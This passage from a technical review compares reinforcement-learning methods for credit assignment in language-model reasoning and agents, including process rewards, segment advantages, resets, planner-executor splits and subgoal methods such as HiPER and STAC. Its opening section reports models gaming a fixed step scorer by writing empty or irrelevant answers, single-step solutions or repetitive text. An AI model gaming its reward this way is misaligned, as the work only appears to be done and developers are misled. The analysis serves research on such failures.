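Extra steps can't raise the minimum score, so padding no longer increases the reward. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the minimum that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores.

Training collapsed by step 25 when the rewards were summed. With the minimum, the model reached the same accuracy on MATH-500, the 500 test problems from Lightman and colleagues, as it did with rewards for correct final answers, in about 30 per cent of the training steps. But the minimum only delayed the exploitation. Around training step 270, the model started to write empty or irrelevant answers, such as "Happy Birthday", and something similar happened in every run that used the process reward model alone. The process reward model gave these texts high scores because it scores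 each reasoning step without information about what follows. The minimum may even encourage very short answers, since each additional reasoning step could receive a low score.

Other design choices led to other exploits. One way of calculating the baseline penalised answers with many steps, so the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step.

Checking the final answer for a tenth of the training problems kept training stable. The table shows average percentage accuracy over five sets of competition problems.

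| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Final answers | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores, minimum rule | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores plus 10% final answers | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Nearly all of the lead in the largest figure, 53.3, comes from one set of 40 problems, on which the combined method solved 82.5 per cent and the others 60 per cent. On the remaining four sets, the three trained versions of that model score within a point of each other. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, so their results don't show whether a run later collapsed.

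Training can collapse even when final answers are checked. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

*Stop Summation* therefore answers only part of DeepSeek's objection. It shows that a better way of combining scores makes process rewards usable for a while in mathematics, where steps are fairly easy to define. It also confirms that a model will eventually exploit a fixed step scorer when nothing else checks its answers.

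### Measuring progress during training

A developer can avoid a learned scorer by sampling new continuations of partial answers during training and measuring progress from them. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides an answer into segments and uses each segment's progress as the advantage for every token in it. The only reward still comes from checking the final answer, and there is a single policy. The method is closest to temporal abstraction, because several tokens share one estimate of their effect, though the model still chooses them one at a time.

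The segments need not be meaningful steps. In the version for short answers, a segment ends once it contains five tokens to which the model gave a low probability, since the solution could have gone differently at those points. This worked better than cutting at line breaks, even with fewer continuations. Segments with two such tokens were only slightly better, and segments with 100 were much worse.

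On GSM8K, a model with 1.1 billion parameters reached 56.7 per cent accuracy with this method and 45.7 per cent with GRPO. Part of the gap comes from a separate change, updating only the low-probability tokens. The ablations make it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

| | All tokens updated | Only low-probability tokens updated |
|---|---|---|
| One advantage per answer (GRPO) | 45.7 | 53.6 |
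| One advantage per segment | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Segment advantages add 9.3 points on their own, but only 3.1 once GRPO also ignores tokens the model was almost certain to write. GRPO can therefore get much of the benefit of finer credit without extra continuations.

Generating the continuations takes a lot of computation when solutions are long. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1 uses about 23,000 tokens on average for problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Guo and colleagues reduce the computation by generating solutions as a tree. The model writes six first segments, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 answers. The value of a first segment is the average result of the 36 answers that follow from it. Every segment also serves as a training example.

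They tested the tree on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long solutions, with a limit of 2,000 and later 4,000 tokens during training. On MATH-500, the tree scored 82.8 per cent at the 4,000-token limit and GRPO scored 75.2. With 32,000 tokens allowed, the scores were 84.8 and 84.0 per cent, and the model before this training scored 83.8. The method seems mostly to have taught the model to use fewer tokens to reach answers it could already find.

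### Going back to the mistake

An agent that has found the halfway position in the maze does best to start its next searches from there. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, similarly restart from partway through a failed solution. Their method, SRPO, shows the model its own failed solution as a numbered list of steps and asks it to identify the first wrong step. The model then writes four new continuations from just before that step. Training compares these four with each other and uses only their new tokens to update the model. The rest of the batch consists of four ordinary answers, written from the problem alone. A second method, RRPO, is the same except that it goes back to a random step.

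A theorem explains why the choice of step could matter. Suppose only a share $p$ of the states the model visits leave room for substantial improvement. For a simplified algorithm that can recognise those states, the number of samples required for the guarantee falls by a factor of $1/p^2$. At $p = 0.1$, the algorithm needs a hundredth of the samples, and the guaranteed improvement per update is five times as large.

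Samanta and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten question sets. Random resets did about as well as GRPO. Resets to the suspected mistake gave the best result on six of the ten sets for the smaller model and seven for the larger one. But on olympiad problems, the larger model scored between 24.9 and 26.0 per cent under every method, and the untrained model was at the top of that range. The biggest gains were on other subjects, where some GRPO runs differed widely, so better reasoning may not be the main cause of those gains.

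The programming results are more convincing. SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO and RRPO two to three times faster, although the evaluation used the training problems with different unit tests. Samanta and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, locate the mistakes. About half of SRPO's resets went back to a point before the mistake. From those points, at least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.3 per cent when the mistake was still in the text.

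A reset position resembles a subgoal more than a step label does, because the model restarts from it. But the position comes from the model's own failed attempt, and nobody has to know in advance which intermediate results a solution needs. The method adds no intermediate reward or second policy.

### Extra weight on planning phrases

HICRA (hierarchy-aware credit assignment) uses hierarchical terms but does not build a hierarchy. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning tokens, such as those in "let's try a different approach", from execution tokens, which carry out calculations and other routine work. To find the planning tokens, they collect phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, group phrases with similar meanings, and keep the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions.

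The evidence for this split between planning and execution tokens comes from observing models during training. Early on, models quickly became more certain about execution tokens. Later, the variety of planning phrases grew along with accuracy and answer length. This is a correlation, and longer answers leave more room for varied phrases regardless of what improves accuracy.

HICRA changes GRPO's advantage $A$ for planning tokens only:

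$$A' = A + \alpha\,|A|, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

HICRA gives a planning token an advantage of 1.2 in a correct answer whose advantage is 1, and −0.8 in a wrong answer whose advantage is −1. A planning phrase equally common in both answers would therefore get a total of 0.4 from HICRA, compared with zero from GRPO. The formula thus encourages planning phrases in general, even those that make no difference to the result.

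With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HICRA scored 73.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, compared with 68.5 for GRPO. On olympiad problems, HICRA scored 72.0 and GRPO 72.7. With Llama-3.1-8B, HICRA scored higher on four of six tests and lower on two, all by about two points or less. HICRA also did better than training with a bonus for uncertainty on all tokens, which suggests that more randomness alone doesn't explain the gains. Giving the same extra weight to randomly chosen phrases would test more directly whether planning matters.

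A single policy chooses one token at a time for a terminal reward, and the sorting into levels happens after the answer is complete, so none of the three parts of decomposition is present here.

### A planner and an executor

Multi-Level Reasoning is much closer to the managers and workers of robotics. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) splits the writing of a solution between two policies. A planner briefly describes the next step, including the kind of reasoning to use and the subgoal to reach. An executor then writes the step in full. A small third model summarises the result for the planner, which can revise its plan before describing the next step. The executor is a complete language model, and the planner is the same model with a small set of extra weights switched on.

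Both policies first learn from about 80,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions that another model had divided into steps, each with a description. They then train with Step-DPO, a 2024 method that applies the DPO loss to single steps by comparing a better and a worse next step after the same text. The two candidates are descriptions for the planner and written-out steps for the executor.

The preferences come from success rates estimated from eight continuations per candidate, with a weighting scheme that makes better use of them. Xiong and colleagues keep a pair only if the logarithms of the two rates differ by more than 0.4, so one rate must be at least about 1.5 times the other. For example, rates of 0.75 and 0.5 just qualify, but rates of 1 and 0.75 don't. This step-level signal serves as an intermediate reward, although the algorithm never adds up rewards.

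Xiong and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, science and logic questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 66.1 per cent over four tests, compared with 60.0 for GRPO. That comparison favours the new method, because training limited GRPO's answers to 4,096 tokens but allowed Step-DPO's continuations up to 8,192. The ablations are more informative because they vary the hierarchy and the step-level signal separately.

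| Average accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Preferences between whole answers | Preferences between steps |
|---|---|---|
| One policy | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| Planner and executor | 55.3 | 66.1 |

Step-level preferences add 7.5 points without the hierarchy and 10.8 with it. The hierarchy adds 3.7 points with whole-answer preferences and 7.0 with step-level ones. Step-level preferences therefore help more than the hierarchy, and combining the two gains 3.3 points more than the sum of their separate effects. All four versions used the same training problems, but the two step-level versions also needed the extra continuations.

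This is the clearest separation of the two among these studies, although "hierarchy" still combines several changes. The planner adds its own weights, written step descriptions and summaries of earlier work. Testing a single policy that writes the same descriptions and summaries would show whether separate policies are necessary.

In a second ablation, Xiong and colleagues removed the planner from a trained 1.5-billion-parameter system, so that the executor had to write the step descriptions itself. Accuracy fell from 86.1 to 84.2 per cent on MATH-500 and from 31.2 to 27.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME. A single policy trained with Step-DPO from the start had reached 81.4 and 24.0 per cent. Without the planner, the system thus kept roughly half of its advantage over the single policy, which suggests that training on described steps accounts for part of that advantage.

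Unlike step labels and text segments, the planner's descriptions are subgoals that the model chooses in advance. But the executor receives no pseudo-reward for reaching them. The preferences used to train it depend only on the chance of a correct final answer, so training favours a step that ignores the planner's instruction if it makes success more likely.

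## Explicit subgoals for language-model agents

An agent that operates a household simulator or a shopping site gets a response from its environment after every action, as agents in mazes and robot tasks do. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, a typical task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet. The agent writes a command such as "go to countertop 1", and the simulator returns a description of what is there. In the *HiPER* experiments, an episode could last 50 turns of up to 512 tokens each, so the agent might write 25,000 tokens before it learned whether it had succeeded.

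The subtasks are also more definite than in mathematics, since every way of doing the cup task requires finding a cup, picking it up and cleaning it. Trying several continuations from the same point, as VinePPO does with text, takes a lot of computation here because each one has to run in the simulator.

The reward in these tasks depends on success, which a program usually checks, for example by testing whether the cup is in the cabinet or whether the agent bought the right product. The experiments therefore test subgoals as a remedy for sparse rewards, but not in preference-based fine-tuning, where the reward depends on how people compare answers.

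Rewards can be very sparse at the start of training. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* reports that Qwen3-0.6B completed 1 of 384 ALFWorld episodes before training. At that rate, only about one in three training updates of 128 episodes each would include a success.

### Values for whole turns

ArCHer (2024) was an early two-level method for multi-turn tasks such as conversations. Its upper level learns the value of whole utterances, so it can carry a reward back from the end of a conversation one utterance at a time. Its lower level trains the policy token by token within each utterance, using the upper level's value as its training signal. In a conversation of ten utterances with 50 tokens each, the reward passes back through ten values instead of 500, and the lower level looks at most 50 tokens ahead.

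ArCHer's upper level can learn from old conversations, while its lower level learns from new ones. According to the same paper, ArCHer therefore needs much less data than methods that use only new conversations at both levels. However, ArCHer has no subgoals. Its upper level evaluates utterances but doesn't choose what the next few should achieve, and its unit of one utterance is too short for a subtask that takes several turns.

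### Keeping a subgoal or replacing it

HiPER adds the missing choice of whether to keep or replace the current subgoal. At each turn, the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then the current subgoal, then an action, each in its own labelled block. After KEEP, it copies the old subgoal word for word, and after SWITCH, it writes a new one. In a task that involved cooling a cup, a trained agent wrote "find and cool a cup", kept this subgoal while it searched three countertops, and replaced it as soon as it had picked up a cup.

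All three decisions come from one network, so HiPER's levels are parts of the text rather than parts of the model. The word "hierarchy" can also refer to a network's layers. Yang and colleagues describe a study by Tan and colleagues, who found that a model's early layers tended to explore and its top layers to refine, and used this finding to train an intermediate layer's predictions before training the whole model. That hierarchy operates across layers at each token, so it doesn't provide decisions that last several steps.

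To assign credit, HiPER uses one value network with two outputs. $V_H(s)$ predicts the return if the agent chooses a new subgoal in state $s$, and $V_L(s,g)$ predicts the return if it pursues subgoal $g$. For a subgoal that starts at turn $t$ and lasts $N$ turns, the error is

$$\delta^{\text{subgoal}} = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^N V_H(s_{t+N}) - V_H(s_t),$$

which has the same form as the update for an option. For an action, it is

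$$\delta^{\text{action}}_t = r_t + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_L(s_t,g).$$

$V_{\text{next}}$ is $V_L(s_{t+1},g)$ while the subgoal continues and $V_H(s_{t+1})$ when the next turn starts a new one. Each advantage is a sum of the current and later errors, with less weight on errors further in the future. For actions, the sum stops where the subgoal ends.

Suppose there is no discounting, and finding a cup raises $V_H$ from 0.5 to 0.7. The subgoal's error is 0.2. If the agent wasted a turn on an empty countertop and $V_L$ fell from 0.55 to 0.45, that action has an error of −0.1, even though the subgoal succeeded.

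The decision to keep or switch has its own advantage. If the agent switches with probability $\beta$, and $q$ is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, the advantage is

$$A^{\text{switch}} = (q - \beta)\,\big[V_H(s) - V_L(s,g_{\text{old}})\big].$$

With $V_H = 0.7$, $V_L = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$, switching has an advantage of 0.12 and keeping has an advantage of −0.08. Option-critic uses the same comparison, $V_H - V_L$, for its stopping rule, and HiPER has similar trouble with how long its subgoals last.

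The developers prove that, if both value outputs are exact, the action advantages vary no more than those of a flat learner that uses the full return and knows only the state. This is because the baseline takes the subgoal into account and a prediction replaces the noisy rewards after the subgoal ends. The prediction would have the same effect if it replaced the rewards after any other turn, whether or not a meaningful subtask ended there. The proof doesn't cover errors in the value network. In one test, replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter value network with one of 0.5 billion lowered success from 95.3 to 87.5 per cent, and from 91.3 to 39.3 per cent on tasks with two objects to fetch.

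HiPER's main tests used ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must buy a product that fits a written description. The strongest flat baseline was GiGPO, which extends GRPO by comparing actions taken in the same state across different attempts. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
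|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.3 | 5.5 | 14.1 | 19.5 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7 | 52.1 | 75.5 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 56.8 | 85.4 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 67.4 | 90.8 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 71.4 | 97.4 | 83.3 |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER passed 80 per cent success on ALFWorld after about 50 updates, while PPO and GRPO took roughly 140. Its lead was especially large on tasks with several parts. When the smaller model had to fetch two objects one after the other, it succeeded 91.3 per cent of the time with HiPER, 76.4 per cent with GiGPO and 56.1 per cent with PPO.

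### How much comes from the prompt

HiPER's agents used a prompt that asked for a subgoal at every turn, while the flat baselines used a different prompt. The developers therefore also trained the flat methods with HiPER's prompt, using the smaller model on ALFWorld.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
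| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | – | 95.3 |

Prompting the agent to write subgoals raised PPO's result by 13.1 points, almost half of the gap between PPO and HiPER, even though PPO still assigned credit to every token as a flat method does. The same prompt did not improve GRPO's result. GiGPO with subgoals came within 4.2 points of HiPER, a difference that could be due to chance, since each method had only three runs and GiGPO's standard deviation was 3.6 points.

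The rest of HiPER's lead over PPO comes partly from its way of assigning credit and partly from a penalty subtracted from the reward whenever the agent chooses KEEP, which discourages it from holding on to one subgoal for the whole episode. Without this penalty, HiPER's success rate was 76.6 per cent, below that of PPO with the same prompt. With a penalty of 0.3 per turn, it was 95.3 per cent, and every penalty tested between 0.1 and 0.5 gave more than 90 per cent.

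With a penalty of 0.3 per KEEP decision, an episode with 15 of them loses 4.5 points, while success adds 10. The penalty is an intermediate reward, but it doesn't measure progress on the task. It also isn't a difference of potentials, so it could change which policy is best. Besides encouraging new subgoals, it lowers the total reward of long episodes, which may help the agent for the same reason that a penalty on every step helps an agent explore a maze. Testing an equal penalty on KEEP and SWITCH would separate these two effects, but the developers did not do this.

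HiPER therefore has decisions that last several turns, but only a weak form of the other two parts of decomposition. The agent gets no pseudo-reward for completing a subgoal, and it uses one set of parameters for both kinds of decision.

### Subgoals that don't last

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* showed that an agent can write subgoals in the right format without getting much temporal abstraction from them. The researchers trained HiPER on Qwen3-0.6B and counted two faults: replacing a subgoal after a single turn, and keeping one that had already lasted eight turns or more.

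By the end of training on ALFWorld, the agent made the first fault on 55 per cent of turns and the second on 15 per cent. Subgoals lasted 1.7 turns on average. A subgoal that changes every turn does little more than describe the next action, and the subgoal-level error then covers barely more than one step. In one of the three runs, only 1.6 per cent of the agent's outputs still had a valid format at the end, yet that agent had succeeded in 81 per cent of its test episodes, so a high success rate does not prove that an agent is using its hierarchy.

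The remedy, called STAC, changes only the advantage for keeping or switching. If $\bar A$ is that advantage after standardisation and $d$ is the number of turns the subgoal has lasted, the new advantage is

$$A' = \bar A - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{SWITCH and } d = 1] - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{KEEP and } d \ge 8].$$

So if a switch after one turn has an advantage of 0.05, it gets −0.05 instead, and training makes it slightly less likely. The task's reward and the value network's targets stay the same. Option-critic's switching penalty discourages only short options, while STAC also discourages very long ones.

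| Best success rate, per cent | GRPO | GiGPO | HiPER | HiPER with STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-0.6B | 37.5 | 59.1 | 83.3 | 91.4 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-0.6B | 44.7 | 51.3 | 61.4 | 69.3 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8 | 12.5 | 28.6 | 52.1 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 17.6 |

With STAC, Qwen3-0.6B kept each ALFWorld subgoal for four turns on average, and it replaced a subgoal after one turn on only 7 per cent of turns. Success on tasks with two objects rose from 23 to 81 per cent, though HiPER's three runs differed widely on these tasks. The gains on Llama-3.2-1B are large compared with the variation between runs, but those on Qwen3-0.6B are less certain, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.055.

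Most of the improvement seems to come from discouraging early switches. On ALFWorld, penalizing early switches alone gave a success rate of 89.2 per cent, while penalizing stale subgoals alone gave 84.1 per cent, about the same as HiPER. But longer subgoals weren't always better. Raising both penalties from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced early switches to 2 per cent of turns, but the success rate fell to 87.5 per cent.

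These results are hard to reconcile with HiPER's own penalty, because HiPER did much better when it was penalized for keeping a subgoal, while STAC improved on HiPER mainly by discouraging early switches. The runs in the table set HiPER's KEEP penalty to zero, so they compare STAC with a version of HiPER that lacks an apparently important part. The STAC paper acknowledges that a tuned penalty, or a simple ban on switching after one turn, might produce the same gains. In a smaller comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models from the HiPER experiments, STAC led on ALFWorld by 3.9 points at the best checkpoint and 4.7 at the end.

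### Splitting the score by subtask

An agent can also get separate feedback on subtasks without choosing any subgoals. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of GRPO. Suppose two attempts at a science experiment both score 0.4, but one agent fails to collect the materials while the other collects them and misreads the result. GRPO gives every token in both attempts the same advantage, so it can't reinforce the second agent's success in collecting the materials.

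Their method, RLDS, uses a handwritten list of four to six subtasks for each type of task. After each attempt, the model grades its own work on every subtask from 1 to 5 and names the turn that decided the outcome of that subtask. If attempt $i$ has reward $R_i$ and grade $g_{i,k}$ on subtask $k$, the subtask's share of the reward is

$$r_{i,k} = R_i\,\frac{g_{i,k}-1}{\sum_j (g_{i,j}-1)}.$$

The subtask's advantage $A_{i,k}$ is this share minus the group's average share for the same subtask. RLDS multiplies it by a fixed importance weight and concentrates it around the decisive turn.

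In the science example, suppose the first attempt is graded 1 for collecting and 5 for interpreting, and the second attempt gets the reverse. In each attempt, the subtask graded 1 gets a share of 0 and the one graded 5 gets a share of 0.4. The average share for each subtask is 0.2, so the second attempt gets an advantage of 0.2 for collecting and −0.2 for interpreting. Tokens near the turn where the agent found the materials become more likely, and those near the misreading become less likely.

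The shares of an attempt always add up to its reward, so the model can't raise the total by giving itself high grades. But a higher grade for one subtask lowers the shares of the others. For example, two attempts might both get a reward of 1, one with grades of 5 and 3 and the other with 5 and 5. The first subtask went equally well in both, but its shares are 0.67 and 0.5, so the better attempt gets a negative advantage for it. If an attempt gets no reward, all its shares are zero whatever its grades, so the split adds no information to a group in which every attempt scored zero.

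The importance weights also weaken the safeguard. If all weights are equal, the weighted advantages add up to a fixed fraction of $R_i - \bar R$, as in a flat method, and only the timing of the credit changes. If the weights differ, the total also depends on the grades. In the grid game FrozenLake, planning a path has a weight of 0.35 and noticing the edge of the grid has a weight of 0.10. Before the group average is subtracted, a successful attempt therefore counts 3.5 times as much if the model gives all the credit to planning as it would if all the credit went to noticing the edge.

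Terzolo and colleagues tested RLDS with a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole. ScienceWorld is a text-based laboratory whose simulator gives partial credit. In HotpotQA, the agent answers questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia searches, and in DeepResearch it researches and writes a report that a language model grades.

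| Task | Relative gain over GRPO | Time per update compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 26.7% ± 4.8% | 0.89 times |
| FrozenLake | 11.7% ± 3.8% | 2.4 times |
| HotpotQA | 1.9% ± 5.1% | 2.3 times |
| DeepResearch | 0.7% ± 1.7% | 1.6 times |

The absolute gains are 11.5 points on ScienceWorld and 9.8 on FrozenLake, while the differences on the other two tasks are within the noise. The error ranges reflect only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. Both methods were trained for the same number of updates, but on FrozenLake this took RLDS 10.3 hours and GRPO 4.3, so GRPO might have caught up in the same time. RLDS also has the model review its worst attempts, retry them from an earlier turn and learn to imitate the successful retries, so the comparison with plain GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the reward.

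The most useful part of this study for a developer may be its three diagnostics for whether the reward is worth splitting. The first is how often the subtask advantages within one attempt have different signs. If an agent does everything well or everything badly, one score is enough. The second is the correlation between the combined subtask advantages and the ordinary GRPO advantages. A value near 1 means that the split hardly changes which attempts the model learns from, while a value around 0.6 means it changes them considerably. The third is how much the advantage varies between tokens of the same attempt. In GRPO, this variation is zero.

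ScienceWorld did well on all three diagnostics. Its decisive turns ranged from about turn 2 for breaking up the goal to turns 11 to 13 for scientific reasoning. HotpotQA and DeepResearch fell short on the first diagnostic, which fits their small gains. Four tasks is a small sample for this kind of test. Careless grading can also make the signs differ, because when two attempts have the same reward, any difference in how the grades divide it must raise one subtask's share and lower another's. A developer also has to start an RLDS training run to see the diagnostics.

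Writing the lists took several tries for each task. Terzolo and colleagues recommend subtasks that follow one another in time, such as planning a search and then extracting evidence. When the lists used general skills such as "reasoning" and "tool use", the model tended to label the same turn as decisive for all of them, and the credit was again nearly uniform.

### Better subgoals or shorter histories

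Subgoals may also help language models by shortening the history they have to reread, a benefit that has little to do with sparse rewards. A model that acts over many turns usually rereads its earlier actions and the replies to them, and this history grows longer and accumulates irrelevant detail. Once the model finishes a subtask, a short record may be enough to replace that part of the history. This resembles the state abstraction in MAXQ, which could leave the passenger's destination out of the taxi's Navigate subtask.

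Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026) built STEP-HRL around this idea in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*. One network serves as three policies. The upper policy chooses the next subtask based on the list of completed ones, the lower policy chooses actions, and a third policy updates a short summary of progress on the current subtask. The lower policy receives only the subtask, the summary and the latest observation, so its input stays about the same length throughout the episode.

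STEP-HRL is closer than HiPER to the classical manager-worker design. The lower policy gets a pseudo-reward of 1 for completing its subtask, and the upper policy gets the environment's reward. The three roles share the policy's parameters, but each has its own value network. The agent first learns to imitate expert episodes that another language model has divided into subtasks and annotated with summaries. Training then continues with offline reinforcement learning on those episodes and others that the trained agent has collected.

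With Llama-3-8B, STEP-HRL succeeded on 97.8 per cent of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and scored 77.8 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. GLIDER, an earlier method with the same two levels but a growing history, reached 75.4 per cent and 68.3. Both methods use subtasks, so subtasks can't explain the difference. It may come from STEP-HRL's shorter input or from the annotated summaries, which gave STEP-HRL extra material to imitate.

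Zhen and colleagues also report that imitation alone, without reinforcement learning, beat the existing methods. Since imitation provides a correct action at every step, that part of the gain can't come from better credit assignment under sparse rewards. Removing the subtasks and letting the agent summarise the whole episode lowered performance on ScienceWorld. This suggests that the hierarchy adds something beyond a shorter input, although the single summary also had to cover much more material.

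*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined subgoals with shorter histories, without using expert episodes. The agent proposes a subgoal and checks after every action whether the subgoal is complete. When it is, the agent replaces that subgoal's history with one line containing the subgoal and the last observation. Training uses GRPO with a reward based on the final result and several small penalties. The agent loses reward for naming an object that isn't in the environment, repeating an action that gets the same reply, or producing output in the wrong format. In successful episodes, it also loses reward for a failed subgoal. The penalties apply only to clear mistakes, so the agent can't collect reward by inventing easy subgoals.

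| Success rate, 3B model, per cent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPIF | 96.1 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| Without the penalties | 90.3 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| Without checking subgoals | 87.8 | 53.9 | 49.2 |
| Without subgoals and shortened history | 73.9 | 46.9 | 43.1 |
| GiGPO | 93.8 | 60.9 | 58.1 |

VirtualHome is another household simulator. The fourth row shows the biggest drop, but the variant tested there removes both the subgoals and the shortened history, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The row's figures also may not come from a separate experiment, since they match the PPO and RLOO results in every ALFWorld category and the GRPO results on the other two benchmarks.

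The token counts don't suggest that shorter inputs were the main cause. On ALFWorld, HIPIF processed 16,600 input tokens per episode, while the version without subgoals processed 37,800. But HIPIF took 16.5 steps instead of 38, so both versions processed about 1,000 tokens per step. HIPIF saved tokens mainly by finishing sooner. Its shortened history may still have helped by keeping more relevant information in the same amount of text.

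Diao and colleagues also applied plain GRPO to HiAgent, an earlier prompting method in which the model sets subgoals and the history of finished ones is compressed. This comparison comes closer to separating the effect of subgoals and shortened histories from that of HIPIF's other features. GRPO with HiAgent reached 85.9 per cent on ALFWorld, compared with 73.4 for GRPO alone, but it was only 2 points ahead on VirtualHome and 3 on ScienceWorld. Flat GiGPO scored higher than GRPO with HiAgent on all three benchmarks.

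### Conflicting rankings

Which of the two methods does better depends on who ran the comparison. The table shows their ALFWorld success rates in three studies.

| Study | Model | GiGPO (flat) | HiPER (hierarchical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HiPER* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7 | 95.3 |
| *HiPER* | Qwen2.5-7B | 90.8 | 97.4 |
| STAC study | Qwen3-0.6B | 59.1 | 83.3 |
| Diao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 93.8 | 88.3 |

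In tests by Diao and colleagues, GiGPO also beat HiPER by about 15 points on both VirtualHome and ScienceWorld. They used GiGPO's training settings for all the reinforcement-learning methods, which may have put HiPER at a disadvantage because it is sensitive to at least one setting, its KEEP penalty. The large lead in the STAC study comes from the smallest model in the table, which almost never succeeded before training.

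It is harder to tell whether stronger models would gain less. HiPER's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld shrank from 24 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 12 with the 7-billion one, partly because success can't exceed 100 per cent. On WebShop, where there was more room to improve, the lead grew from 15 points to 17. None of the models trained in this research has more than 8 billion parameters. A much stronger model may divide a household task into sensible steps without special training, but it would also be given longer tasks, on which successes are again rare.
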